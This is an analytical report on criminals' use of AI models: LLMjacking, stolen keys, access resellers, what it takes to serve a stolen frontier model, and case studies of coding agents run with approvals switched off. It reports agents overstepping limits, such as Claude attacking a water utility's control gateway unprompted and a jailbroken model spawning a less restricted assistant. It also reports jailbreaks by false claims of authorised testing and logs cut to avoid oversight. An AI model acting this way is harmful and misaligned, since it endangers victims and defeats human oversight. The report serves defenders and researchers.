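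Side effects could go beyond mistakes. Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that after it jailbroke the open-weight model Kimi 2.6, the model gave instructions for making a bomb but would not plan a bombing. It then created a second assistant with fewer restrictions. Mindgard was most concerned that the model kept producing dangerous material without further prompting. But the researchers had told it to "abandon all caution", so it is hard to know how much of this they had asked for. A model with altered weights might also behave differently from a jailbroken one.

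A group could first test the altered model on harmless tasks, without giving it access to anything important. Such testing matters more if the model can act as well as write, and 48% of the computers in the SentinelLABS survey advertised models that could use tools.

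## Stolen accounts and hijacked model servers

A criminal without the hardware for a good model can steal the use of one, through the key to a company's account or a server left open to the internet. The security company Sysdig says it coined the word LLMjacking for this in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

Early thieves mostly wanted stolen accounts to run chatbots. In June 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked a key to an Amazon cloud account that gave access to AI models. Attackers tried the key within minutes, and about 40 days later they sent more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days. The vast majority were sexual role-play, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. This suggests the thieves were running a chatbot service at Permiso's expense.

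By June 2026 Sysdig was watching an attacker use an exposed model server to do the reasoning for an automated hacking tool. The attacker was still testing the tool, and Sysdig did not see it attack anyone else.

### Zerofot

Many keys are easy to steal because their owners accidentally left them in files on the open internet. Zerofot, an operation documented by the security firm Gambit Security, searched for such files automatically. Its main tool downloaded them, picked out anything that looked like a key or password, and tried it on the matching service. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and credentials, about 60 a day, from 1,742 computers, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

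Many of the keys had nothing to do with AI. Some were for Google Gemini, OpenAI and Anthropic, but others were for GitHub and Amazon's cloud. According to Falcon Internet's company blog, 661 were SSH private keys, which let the holder log in to a server. So Zerofot can't have collected more than about 2,300 keys to AI models, and the real number is probably far lower.

The tool stole keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The operator built it with the two companies' commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, after passing the work off as authorised.

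Zerofot automatically tested each key before the operator counted it, since nobody will pay for a key that doesn't work. Google found another group that checked stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alarms.

According to the Finnish magazine ETN, Check Point uses Zerofot to illustrate the first stage of a trade in which thieves collect keys and relay services then sell access to the models those keys unlock. Neither ETN nor Help Net Security names a buyer for Zerofot's stolen keys.

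### What Symantec's decoy recorded

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of a criminal agent took it for a real model and sent it their full instructions, along with definitions of about 74 tools. Symantec published the case on 21 October.

The model's instructions were to scan the internet for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, which use the victim's computing power to earn money. It was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, which the operators called "Skynet" mode.

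Symantec saw much less than this happen. The decoy recorded the instructions but ran none of the tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. A day later, a second request from a different address contained a hidden script for installing a miner. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the decoy stored that too, without running it.

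TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* nevertheless says that the agent stole credentials and installed miners, and notes that Symantec's report gives no number of victims. The agent may well have done both elsewhere, but the decoy shows only that somebody told it to.

The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files. The total is a rough measure of how many are searching, but weak evidence of how widely this particular agent was used.

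It is also unclear whether any model could have kept going for 100,000 steps. ETN reports that Check Point counts about 17,600 steps in the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but 100,000 looks more like an instruction not to stop than an estimate of the work. In September, Google said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE.

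The instructions are better evidence of what the operators wanted. The operators had considered human approval for an agent that was supposed to choose its own victims, and had ruled it out.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, recorded someone loading Strix, an agent made for security testing, onto a hijacked server and choosing a French shopping site for it to attack. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, the operator told the agent to run for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) adds that the agent was also told to keep the tool's name out of any records, which protected the operator.

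The attackers Symantec described wanted to stay hidden, but they carelessly sent their whole toolkit to a stranger's machine without checking that it was running a real model. Anyone who hijacks a server takes some of this risk, because whoever controls the machine can read what they send.

### The market for stolen access

Google has found that some criminals in this trade specialize in breaking into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access to many models and sell it to subscribers. One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

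Google believes that Jet Night can profit only with stolen keys, and the figures support this. One of its suppliers used a victim's account to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. At just under $2 a call, $60 would pay for about 30 calls. The high price per call also suggests long requests, like those from a coding agent, rather than short questions to a chatbot.

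Other sellers advertise much bigger discounts. Google found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google itself at up to 97% off, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports. At that rate, a $200 subscription would cost $6. The reseller silver.inc, which researchers exposed earlier, offered 40 to 60% off, according to Techzine.

Average underground prices for accounts with Gemini, Claude and some coding tools more than doubled in 2026 as demand rose, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). Stolen accounts may still sell at a discount, since a very low price can double and stay below the official price.

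Some sellers guarantee a free replacement if the provider bans the account. This guarantee makes sense only if bans are common enough to worry customers, so it is indirect evidence that providers catch some of this use. It also means a ban may interrupt a buyer only until the seller sends a new key. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims discovered the theft and cancelled their keys.

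Buyers cannot enforce the guarantee, and the forum researchers found that some sellers of Claude access have nothing to sell. Some resellers get their cheap access by exploiting free trial credits rather than through break-ins, as Kirk (2026) explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, written for the login company Okta.

Victims lose far more than sellers earn. Mandiant handled cases in 2026 in which a company's bill grew by over $100,000 in a day. In several of them, the cloud provider's AI services were off in the company's account until the intruders turned them on, so a business can get a large bill for AI it never used.

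The theft can also be fast. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports a campaign that made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second, compared with an average of about 17 a second for Jet Night's supplier. CrowdStrike says the campaign did large-scale financial and operational damage, but doesn't name the victim or give a sum. At 1,600 requests a second, an alert that somebody has to read is of little use, and only an automatic limit would help.

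### Stolen keys that pay for the search for more

Symantec thought the agent it reported on was designed to sustain itself, because its tools for finding more keys and open servers could supply model access for the next attack. Amazon has since reported a campaign that seems to have worked this way.

Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys captured records from agents running on ARTEX, a freely available attack tool. The agents searched for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the keys from those applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The model that ran the search was then billed to keys from this pool. Amazon called this "a self-sustaining operation", according to The Vanguard USA.

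Much of this comes from the agents' own notes, which they sent to the decoys with their requests. The notes list hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Agents can also be wrong about what they are doing. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* describes an earlier attack on an Amazon customer in which the attacker tried to use accounts that didn't exist. Researchers took this as a sign that a model had invented them.

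Amazon links the campaign, with moderate confidence, to several groups connected to China, so the people behind it may not have been ordinary criminals. But a criminal group could copy the method, which needs only free software and other people's keys.

When operators pay for their own model use, the cost gives them a reason to notice if an agent gets stuck in a loop or continues after the job is done. This matters for safety because cost is one of the few limits on an agent that nobody has to design. With stolen keys, a runaway agent costs its operator nothing, so it continues until the operator intervenes, it reaches its step limit or the keys run out.

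### Who can still cut off the thief

A thief using a stolen key appears to be the victim, so a ban locks out the victim while the thief moves to another account. But the requests still go to the provider's computers, so its safeguards apply and it can revoke the key. The attackers Symantec described evidently expected refusals, since they put their instructions inside a jailbreak for commercial models.

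Google disabled accounts and other assets connected to several of the campaigns it reported. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. These cases show that providers can stop criminals, but not how often they do, because providers can't report misuse they didn't detect.

A provider may also see a problem and act too late. In Permiso's 2024 experiment, Amazon warned Permiso on the day the key leaked but didn't restrict the key until 1 August, more than five weeks later. The heaviest use came around then or just afterwards, so the restriction apparently didn't prevent it. Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed and that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice. That is fair, but the experiment still resembles real thefts, because the customers whose keys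 get stolen are careless too.

Some of the evidence exists only if the victim has request logging turned on. In the attack that eSecurity Planet describes, logging was off in the victim's Amazon account, so the victim had no record of what the thief asked Claude, DeepSeek and other models. A mixer can also limit what the provider sees by spreading one customer's requests across many stolen accounts, so that no single account shows the whole job.

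Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew that an attacker who doesn't use the stolen model heavily might go unnoticed.

A hijacked self-hosted server has no provider to notice the misuse. Ollama, the program running on the 175,000 exposed computers in the SentinelLABS survey, doesn't require a password by default. The model may still refuse some requests, but only the owner could monitor the rest or switch the machine off, and an owner who left it open by accident probably isn't watching. Attackers find exposed servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy model server that an internet-scanning service found within three hours. An hour later, visitors were checking what it could do.

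But an exposed server doesn't always contain a model. LiteLLM, which Zenity also saw attackers hijack, is a gateway that can pass requests to hosted models through its owner's paid accounts. The provider of those models can monitor requests that a thief sends this way.

Exposed servers mostly run small models, and a thief who wants a larger one usually has to accept a provider's oversight. The alternative is to install an open-weight model on a victim's machines, as a suspected espionage group did in cases Google observed.

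Criminals have also stolen companies' private models. In one case Mandiant investigated, attackers took a healthcare company's model along with its drug research and threatened to release both unless the company paid. That threat works whether or not the thieves can run the model.

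## The hardware and skill needed to serve a frontier-size model

To use a stolen model, thieves have to serve it, which means keeping it loaded in memory and using it to answer requests. The leading developers don't disclose the size of their closed models, so the best available example is Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released publicly on 29 October 2026.

The model has 1.05 trillion weights, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), and uses about 52 billion of them for each token, a piece of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. Most of the model consists of 128 parts called experts, and only four of them, plus one shared expert, process each token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

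### How much memory the weights take

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 8 bits, Mistral Large 4 takes 1,050 GB. Rounding each weight to 4 bits should halve that to 525 GB, with some loss of accuracy. Lautier's article *Mistral Large 4*, on the French site Mac4Ever, puts the actual 4-bit file at about 610 GB. The file is larger than the calculated size because compressed files also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model at higher precision.

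Models of this size run on accelerators, specialised chips with their own fast memory. A common server contains eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Each has 141 GB of memory, according to the cloud company Spheron, for a total of 1,128 GB. The 8-bit version leaves only 78 GB free, and the model needs some of that to store a record of the text it has processed. This record grows with the length of the text, so it can become large when an agent works for hours. The 4-bit version leaves over 500 GB free, which makes it more practical on this server.

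A closed frontier model could be larger than Mistral Large 4, so the table shows what models two and five times as large would need, assuming that 4-bit file size grows in proportion to model size.

| Total weights | Size at 8 bits | Size at 4 bits | H200 servers at 8 bits | H200 servers at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 610 GB | 1, barely | 1 |
| 2.1 trillion | 2,100 GB | 1,220 GB | 2 | 2 |
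| 5.25 trillion | 5,250 GB | 3,050 GB | 5 | 3 |

Newer accelerators reduce these numbers. NVIDIA's B200 has 192 GB of memory, and Mistral asks for only four B200s, or four of the later B300s, to run the 4-bit version. Lautier reports that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 chips. Someone who steals a finished model skips training, which is far more expensive than running the model.

Some home computers can hold a heavily compressed copy. The software company Unsloth has published versions of 302 to 378 GB, at about 2 bits per weight, which fit on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. Nobody has published measurements of how much worse these copies are, so a criminal who used one might lose much of the capability that made the model worth having.

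### What a server costs

Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, so it is easiest to start from $1 an hour for each accelerator and multiply. The last column assumes $3 for illustration.

| Rental | Cost at $1 per accelerator-hour | Cost at $3 per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One server of eight, for a day | $192 | $576 |
| One server of eight, for a month | $5,840 | $17,520 |
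| Five servers, for a month | $29,200 | $87,600 |

Buying tokens from Mistral is much cheaper for most users. The company charges $0.70 per million input tokens, $2.10 per million output tokens, and $0.07 per million cached input tokens, which are text its computers have already processed. Agents use a lot of cached input because they resend most of their history at every step.

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second all month, and each comes with two tokens of new input and 17 of cached input. Mistral would charge about $616 a month for that agent. At $3 an hour per GPU, a month's rent for one server would equal the charge for about 28 such agents, which would process roughly 75 billion tokens, so renting would be cheaper only above that volume. For short requests with no caching and three tokens of input for each token of output, renting would become cheaper at about 17 billion tokens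 a month.

One server might not manage 28 agents at that speed. To write a token, the accelerators have to read the weights it uses from memory, and eight H200s can together read about 38,400 GB a second. A single agent needs about 52 GB per token at 8 bits, so its maximum speed is more than 700 tokens a second. But 28 agents need different experts. If the choice of experts is random, each round of 28 tokens uses about 59% of them, or some 630 GB of weights, and the maximum drops to about 60 tokens a second for each agent. Real speeds are lower, because the accelerators also have to calculate and exchange results. The 4-bit version would raise the maximum to around 100 tokens a second for each agent.

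So at $3 an hour, a group would have to keep its server running near capacity day and night to match Mistral's price. Mistral can share each machine among many customers, but a criminal group has only its own work unless it sells access to others.

The comparison would be different for a stolen frontier model, because the developer's hosted version probably costs more than Mistral's. If it cost ten times as much and the stolen copy needed five servers, renting those servers would be cheaper than paying for the hosted version once a group ran about 14 agents. Stolen access to a hosted model is still far cheaper, when it works. The $17,520 for one server would buy nearly 300 monthly subscriptions to Jet Night, at about $60 each.

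A group might reasonably pay more to avoid a provider that monitors its activity, but the cost would affect how it worked. A rented server costs the same whether it is idle or busy, so the group would have a reason to run many agents at once. A small crew cannot check every important step of 14 or 28 agents that run nonstop.

### Why a botnet cannot do the job

Some criminals already run botnets, which are networks of thousands of hijacked computers controlled from one place. A botnet may have more combined memory than any server, but it is a poor way to run one large model.

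If each device has 8 GB of memory to spare, holding the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would take at least 77 devices, each with a different slice. Each token has to pass through the slices in order, and the model cannot start the next token until it has finished the current one. If each hop between homes takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes about 2.3 seconds and a 500-token answer takes 19 minutes. An agent that needs hundreds of such answers would take days. By contrast, the accelerators in a server sit centimetres apart and exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second.

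Home devices also drop off the network when their owners switch them off. Even if each of the 77 were online 99% of the time, they would all be online at once less than half the time. The group could keep spare copies of each slice, but it would then need more devices and something to manage them. Many botnets consist of routers and cameras, which have far less than 8 GB of memory.

A patient group could still use such a network for bulk work where speed doesn't matter, because different slices could process different requests at the same time. It would make more sense to give each hijacked computer its own small model. NVIDIA lists three small Mistral models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion weights, as compatible with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home. It doesn't list llama.cpp for Mistral Large 3, the 675-billion-weight predecessor of Large 4. But even a thousand copies of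 a small model would only let the group do more easy work, not the harder work that requires a frontier model.

### Starting a published model

Running a published model takes little skill once the hardware is available. Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* gives one command to install vLLM, a free serving program, and another to start Mistral Large 3 on a server with eight H200s. Someone who has managed ordinary web servers could probably do it in a day.

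Serving a model well is harder, because some mistakes produce no error message. PremAI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3* warns that with the wrong format settings, the program splits text into tokens differently from how it was split in the model's training. The model still answers, but the quality drops, especially when it has to use tools. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* describes another case, in which older versions of the serving program load the model but mishandle its tool requests.

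Compression can also hurt performance on long inputs. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* reports that the 4-bit version does worse on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens and recommends the 8-bit version for those. Agents often build up long inputs, so the 4-bit version may be the wrong choice for them even though it needs less memory.

These faults waste money and also make failures harder to diagnose. If an agent sends a garbled command to a tool, its operator may not know whether the model made a bad decision or the serving software corrupted its output. To learn from its failures, a group would have to tell the two apart, which would require test results from a copy of the model that it knew was working.

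Running a model across several servers is harder still. Spheron says that splitting Mistral Large 3 across machines adds "significant operational complexity" and advises most users to stay on one, which they can do because the model fits. A model five times the size of Mistral Large 4 doesn't fit on a single H200 server even at 4 bits, so whoever stole it would have to split it across servers from the start.

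### Rebuilding the software for a stolen one

Mistral publishes instructions for running its models because it wants people to run them. A closed developer keeps its serving software private, so thieves who took only the weights would have no program to run them. They would need to work out how the parts of the model fit together, how it divides text into tokens, and what format it uses for instructions and tool requests. The developer may also have written its software for its own data centres, or for chips that few others have.

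This work takes time even for a model's makers. Mistral's engineers said they "didn't have enough time" to make Mistral Large 3 work with transformers, a widely used software library, and asked volunteers to do it. Mistral had the complete design and the people who wrote it. A thief with neither would probably need engineers who had built serving systems before, and the work might take them weeks or months. This is a guess, because there is no public record of a criminal group trying.

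How much software the thieves would have to rebuild depends on what they took besides the weights. Attackers who broke into an AI media-generation company stole source code, prompts and model scripts and used them for extortion, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, which summarises Google's findings. Intruders who reach a developer's weights may well reach its software too. An employee who helped with the theft could know how to use that software, and might help the group more than a second server would.

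Much of the design may also resemble that of published models, since developers borrow from each other. This would help a criminal group get the model to produce sensible text. Matching the original's performance is a separate task, and the group might not notice if the model fell short.

### What hardware criminals have obtained

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's analysts regard "the cost of premium model access and high-performance compute" as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. Attackers can avoid this cost by using a victim's cloud account. Criminals have done this for years to mine cryptocurrency, and Jamie Collier of Google told journalists that the theft of AI computing is the new version of it, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega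 przed LLMjackingiem*.

The most detailed case dates from April 2026. An intruder got into a company's Google Cloud account with a key that a developer had accidentally exposed, and set up an AI system there. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* says that the intruder started several large computers and applied for a higher quota of NVIDIA RTX 6000 accelerators. It doesn't say how many accelerators the intruder requested or whether the application succeeded. These cards have at most 96 GB of memory each, so Mistral Large 4 would need at least seven of them at 4 bits per weight.

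It is also unclear whether the intruder ran a model on the victim's machines. The system included LiteLLM, a gateway that needs no accelerators because it passes requests to models hosted elsewhere. The intruder had also switched on Google's Gemini service in the account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes some other intruders in Google's reports who used victims' accounts to host gateways and agents.

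Check Point Research's *9th February* (2026) describes a second case, in which intruders gained full control of an Amazon cloud customer's account in under ten minutes and also started computers with accelerators. It does not say what the intruders ran on them.

In the clearest example of attackers running their own model, an espionage group that had attacked American hospitals installed a model directly on compromised computers, which let it avoid monitoring by commercial providers. Google calls the group UNC6508 (DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*). The model's size isn't public. LB.ua reports that criminal groups also install models on victims' cloud servers, but its only example is a Chinese espionage group.

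None of these cases shows criminals running a trillion-weight model, but they do show that attackers can get accelerators without paying for them. The bills from stolen model access also suggest that money would not be the limit. Some victims lost $100,000 in a day, according to Help Net Security, which would rent about 170 eight-accelerator servers for a day at $3 per accelerator per hour.

The cloud company's controls are a more serious obstacle. The company caps how many accelerators a customer can use, which is presumably why the intruder in April had to apply for more. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* points out that firms managing cloud accounts may notice such requests, or a sudden rise in costs, before the customer does. An intruder who loses the account has to find another with enough accelerators and copy the model there. Copying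 610 GB takes about 80 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is a minor obstacle.

A group with a stolen frontier model would have another reason to avoid victims' accounts. If the victim or the cloud company discovered the intrusion, investigators could find the weights and recognise whose they were. The group would also be leaving its most valuable possession on a machine that somebody else controls. Because it could lose the machine at any moment, it would be tempted to use the model before testing it.

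### A lone operator, a crew and a syndicate

One person working alone could run a published model the size of Mistral Large 4. Renting a server costs a few hundred dollars a day at the assumed price, and the instructions are free. Few would bother, because buying tokens or stolen access is cheaper and easier. Almost no one working alone could run a stolen frontier model that came without its software, except perhaps an engineer who had worked on such systems.

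A mid-size ransomware crew could probably buy one server with the proceeds of a single successful extortion, but it may lack people with the skills to run a model on it, as The Gentlemen did. It could hire someone to set up a published model, and might be able to run a stolen one that fitted on a single server and came with working software. If the software was missing or the model needed several servers, the crew would more likely sell the weights or use them for extortion.

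A rich syndicate, with a payroll like Conti's, could rent five servers for $87,600 a month and hire several engineers. If it rented through a front company, there would be payment records, and the supplier might ask questions. It could buy the servers instead, but each one, with eight H200s, draws up to about 10 kilowatts, as much as five large electric heaters, and needs industrial cooling and a fast connection. The equipment would also be hard to move if the police came looking. The syndicate could cover the rent by selling access to about 1,460 subscribers at Jet Night's price, but it would then be responsible for letting strangers use a frontier model.

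## Small operators with coding agents, 2025 and 2026

A small operator with an ordinary computer can use a commercial coding agent for much of the work that a model on an eight-accelerator server would do. By default, agents such as Claude Code and Codex require the user's approval for many commands, but the user chooses the task, sets the permissions and decides which records to keep. How criminals use those settings is some of the best evidence of how they would run a model without a provider.

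### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. In about a month, the campaign may have hit 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The report gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 for the demands but also mentions higher ones.

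The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions for every session. It contained a false claim that the work was authorised security testing, a list of preferred methods and a seven-step checklist for each new network. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and that the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions.

| Decision | The operator's part | Claude Code's part |
|---|---|---|
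| Which organisations to attack | Set priorities and supplied some access details | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones |
| How to break in | Listed preferred methods | Chose how to proceed and wrote new tools when earlier ones failed |
| Which data to take | Asked for confidential records and passwords | Selected, copied and sorted the files |
| How much to demand | Not described | Worked out sums from the victim's financial records |
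| What the ransom note said | Asked for anonymous contact channels | Wrote it, with deadlines and threats specific to the victim |

Who chose the victims is less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic calls the targeting opportunistic, so the victims were probably whichever organisations the scans found to be vulnerable, but it doesn't say who made the final choice. The operator probably had more say over how to make money from them. For at least one victim the agent drew up a "profit plan" with four options, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling its data or extorting individual donors, which suggests that a person was expected to choose between them.

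The operator gave up most other chances to approve the agent's actions. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a session, the operator had turned off confirmations, told the agent to act without hesitation, and ordered it to move on to the next victim when it finished.

The instructions did limit the agent in ways that protected the operator, by stressing stealth and telling it to create as few files as possible. Anthropic mentions no system or kind of victim that was off limits, although some ransomware groups claim to spare hospitals. In another reconstruction, the agent reported that it could now destroy a victim's backups, encrypt the whole network and alter customer records. The operator was using stolen data for extortion and seems not to have wanted any of this, but with confirmations off, the agent would not have needed approval to do it.

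The operator told the agent to keep logs, probably to track stolen passwords and let a new session continue the last one's work. The logs could also have helped the operator diagnose failures, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone used them that way. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

### Nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached tax records, patient files and electoral systems. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* credits the discovery to Gambit Security, which recovered files from the operator's servers. The operator used Claude Code to break in and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. The AI executed more than 5,000 commands, according to Express Computer. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* says Claude Code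 executed about 75% of the commands sent to government computers.

Some accounts differ on the basic facts. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, and an early report, Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counts ten agencies and a financial institution as victims. The motive is unknown. Express Computer presents the breach as financially motivated crime, but tax and electoral records could be as useful for espionage as for fraud.

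The operator seems to have stayed fairly involved. Security Affairs reports more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, or about 20 a day over seven weeks. With the later count of 5,000 commands, that makes about five commands per prompt, though the ratio is rough because the two figures come from different stages of Gambit's investigation. A prompt also needn't involve any checking, since it can just tell the agent to continue.

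It is less clear whether a person approved each new target. Express Computer describes an automatic loop in which the second system analysed stolen data and sent instructions back to the first. But in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Gambit's Curtis Simpson says that ChatGPT wrote thousands of reports for the human operator specifying which internal targets to attack next. If Simpson is right, a person could have rejected a target, but even 2,000 reports would have meant about 40 a day, leaving little time to think about each one.

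The clearest example of missing limits comes from the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, helped Gambit investigate and examined over 350 files, most of them AI-written attack scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* says that the operator had got into the utility's office network and asked Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that connected the office network to systems for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. Although the operator had shown no earlier interest in such equipment and little knowledge of it, Claude identified the server as a valuable target, researched the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated password-guessing attack on the server. The attack failed, and Dragos found no sign that the operator reached the control systems.

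An agent with a general instruction to explore went on to attack a possible route into a city's water system. Dragos doesn't say whether the operator approved the password attack. Either the operator knowingly took that risk, or no effective rule kept the agent within the office network.

Dragos warns against making too much of this. It has not seen AI autonomously disrupt industrial systems in real attacks, and Claude used familiar techniques. But the speed impressed Dragos. Claude wrote the main attack tool, a 17,000-line script, and kept revising it during the intrusion as parts of it failed. This is a form of testing and learning from failure, but it happened on the victims' live systems and was meant to make the attack work.

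### Four set-ups on open servers

On 21 October 2026 CrowdStrike published a report on four previously unknown groups that had used AI agents between May and August. All four had left their harnesses on publicly readable web servers. They had also bypassed the safeguards of commercial models, often by presenting the attacks as authorised testing, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

The first operator, who spoke Spanish and English, attacked at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina. The Belarusian technology site kv.by reports that the operator stole passwords and took medical records from at least one victim. In the operator's harness, one Claude Code agent, the Supervisor, chose each step from a prepared attack plan, and a second, the Executor, carried it out. The targets show that the operator either had no rule against attacking healthcare or ignored one.

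The second operator probably spoke Chinese and had more than 20 targets, including government bodies in two countries and companies in Brazil and the United States. The motive could have been espionage, crime or both. The operator built two harnesses, one in which Claude Code worked almost alone and one in which it divided tasks among specialised agents. The operator may have been comparing the two on real victims.

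The third operator, in Indonesia, knew little about security. The Japanese site Mynavi News reports that this person relied on 819 skills, which are ready-made sets of instructions that an agent can load for a particular job. Most came from public collections, so a stranger could have hidden instructions in one that made the agent act against the operator. Reading all 819 at five minutes each would take 68 hours, and someone who needed these skills might not have recognized the hidden instructions.

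Even so, the novice broke into several Indonesian government domains and some private companies. Cisco Talos found that novices generally had limited success with AI, while advanced users could do much more, so this one may have been unusual or chosen easy targets. According to kv.by, the novice sometimes had to prompt the model manually to keep it trying to get past the victim's defences. The novice therefore took part in the attack only to keep the agent going when it stopped. The motive is unknown.

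The fourth group, which spoke Russian, stole data about corporate customers from an American company that makes customer-management software. It also attacked other technology companies in Russia, Kyrgyzstan and the United States. The group typed one command to start a seven-stage process and left Claude Code to choose most of the methods. The single command suggests that the process ran without waiting for approval between stages, though the group could have watched and interrupted it.

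The published accounts of these four groups mention no system that an agent had to avoid, and they contain little about logs. All four left enough material for CrowdStrike to reconstruct their methods, but files on an open server may have been left there by accident and don't show that anyone reviewed them.

### What a supervising agent supervises

One of the agents in the Argentine case was a "Supervisor". Whether it served as a safety measure depends on what it could stop and what it checked for. It might only have assigned tasks to the other agents, or it might have been able to make them undo their work, even if that delayed the job.

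The Supervisor selected steps from the operator's plan and presumably had to judge whether each one had worked before moving on. Neither kv.by nor Mynavi News describes it refusing a step because the step might cause harm.

A fixed plan gives the operator some control. The Executor had less freedom than Claude had inside the Mexican water utility, where a general request to explore led to an attack on the control gateway. The operator could also have added a rule against anything that might interrupt patient care, and told the Supervisor to enforce it. But this would be weak protection, because both agents used Claude Code and could easily make the same mistakes. If both were also acting on the same false story about authorised testing, the Supervisor would have little reason to object to an attack. The Supervisor might also depend on the Executor's own account of its actions.

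Other harnesses divide work in similar ways. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which a main agent assigned work to planner and worker agents, and a person stepped in at decision points. Adding agents helps such a system handle a larger job, but the added agents won't necessarily have a reason to refuse the work.

Human supervision can be just as narrow. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* describes a 2025 campaign that also used Claude Code, in which a person controlled the move from each phase of the attack to the next. This is the clearest case here of regular human approval. But the person was checking whether the agent had done enough to move on, so an agent that had crashed a victim's server along the way could still have passed.

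Operators also have a financial reason not to add a checking agent, because every check uses more tokens. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that the two groups with simpler harnesses still broke into many organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to larger campaigns was the cost of tokens rather than the difficulty of building the software.

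### Permissions and logs

At least two other exposed operators had removed approval steps. CloudSEK, a security company, found the working files of a Chinese-speaking, financially motivated operator who ran several coding agents with every safety approval switched off. The operator assigned tasks and monitored the agents through the messaging app Telegram, and could presumably have used it to tell an agent to stop. But someone who follows an agent through its messages may not learn about a problem that the agent fails to report.

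Unit 42 found another operator who had removed permission checks from four coding tools. This operator had also set Codex to store less of its output, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex chat logs from the server.

That choice shows how operational security can conflict with learning from failures. If an agent attacks the wrong computer, a log of its prompts and commands may be the only way to find out why. The same log can help the police, and Cisco Talos has used logs left behind by coding tools to study what attackers do. An operator could encrypt the logs, but that takes more care than most of these people showed. Criminal practice varies, since the extortionist in Anthropic's report wanted logs, while the operator Unit 42 described cut them back. A group that had stolen a frontier model would have more to fear from an investigation and might keep even fewer logs.

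### Checking the reports

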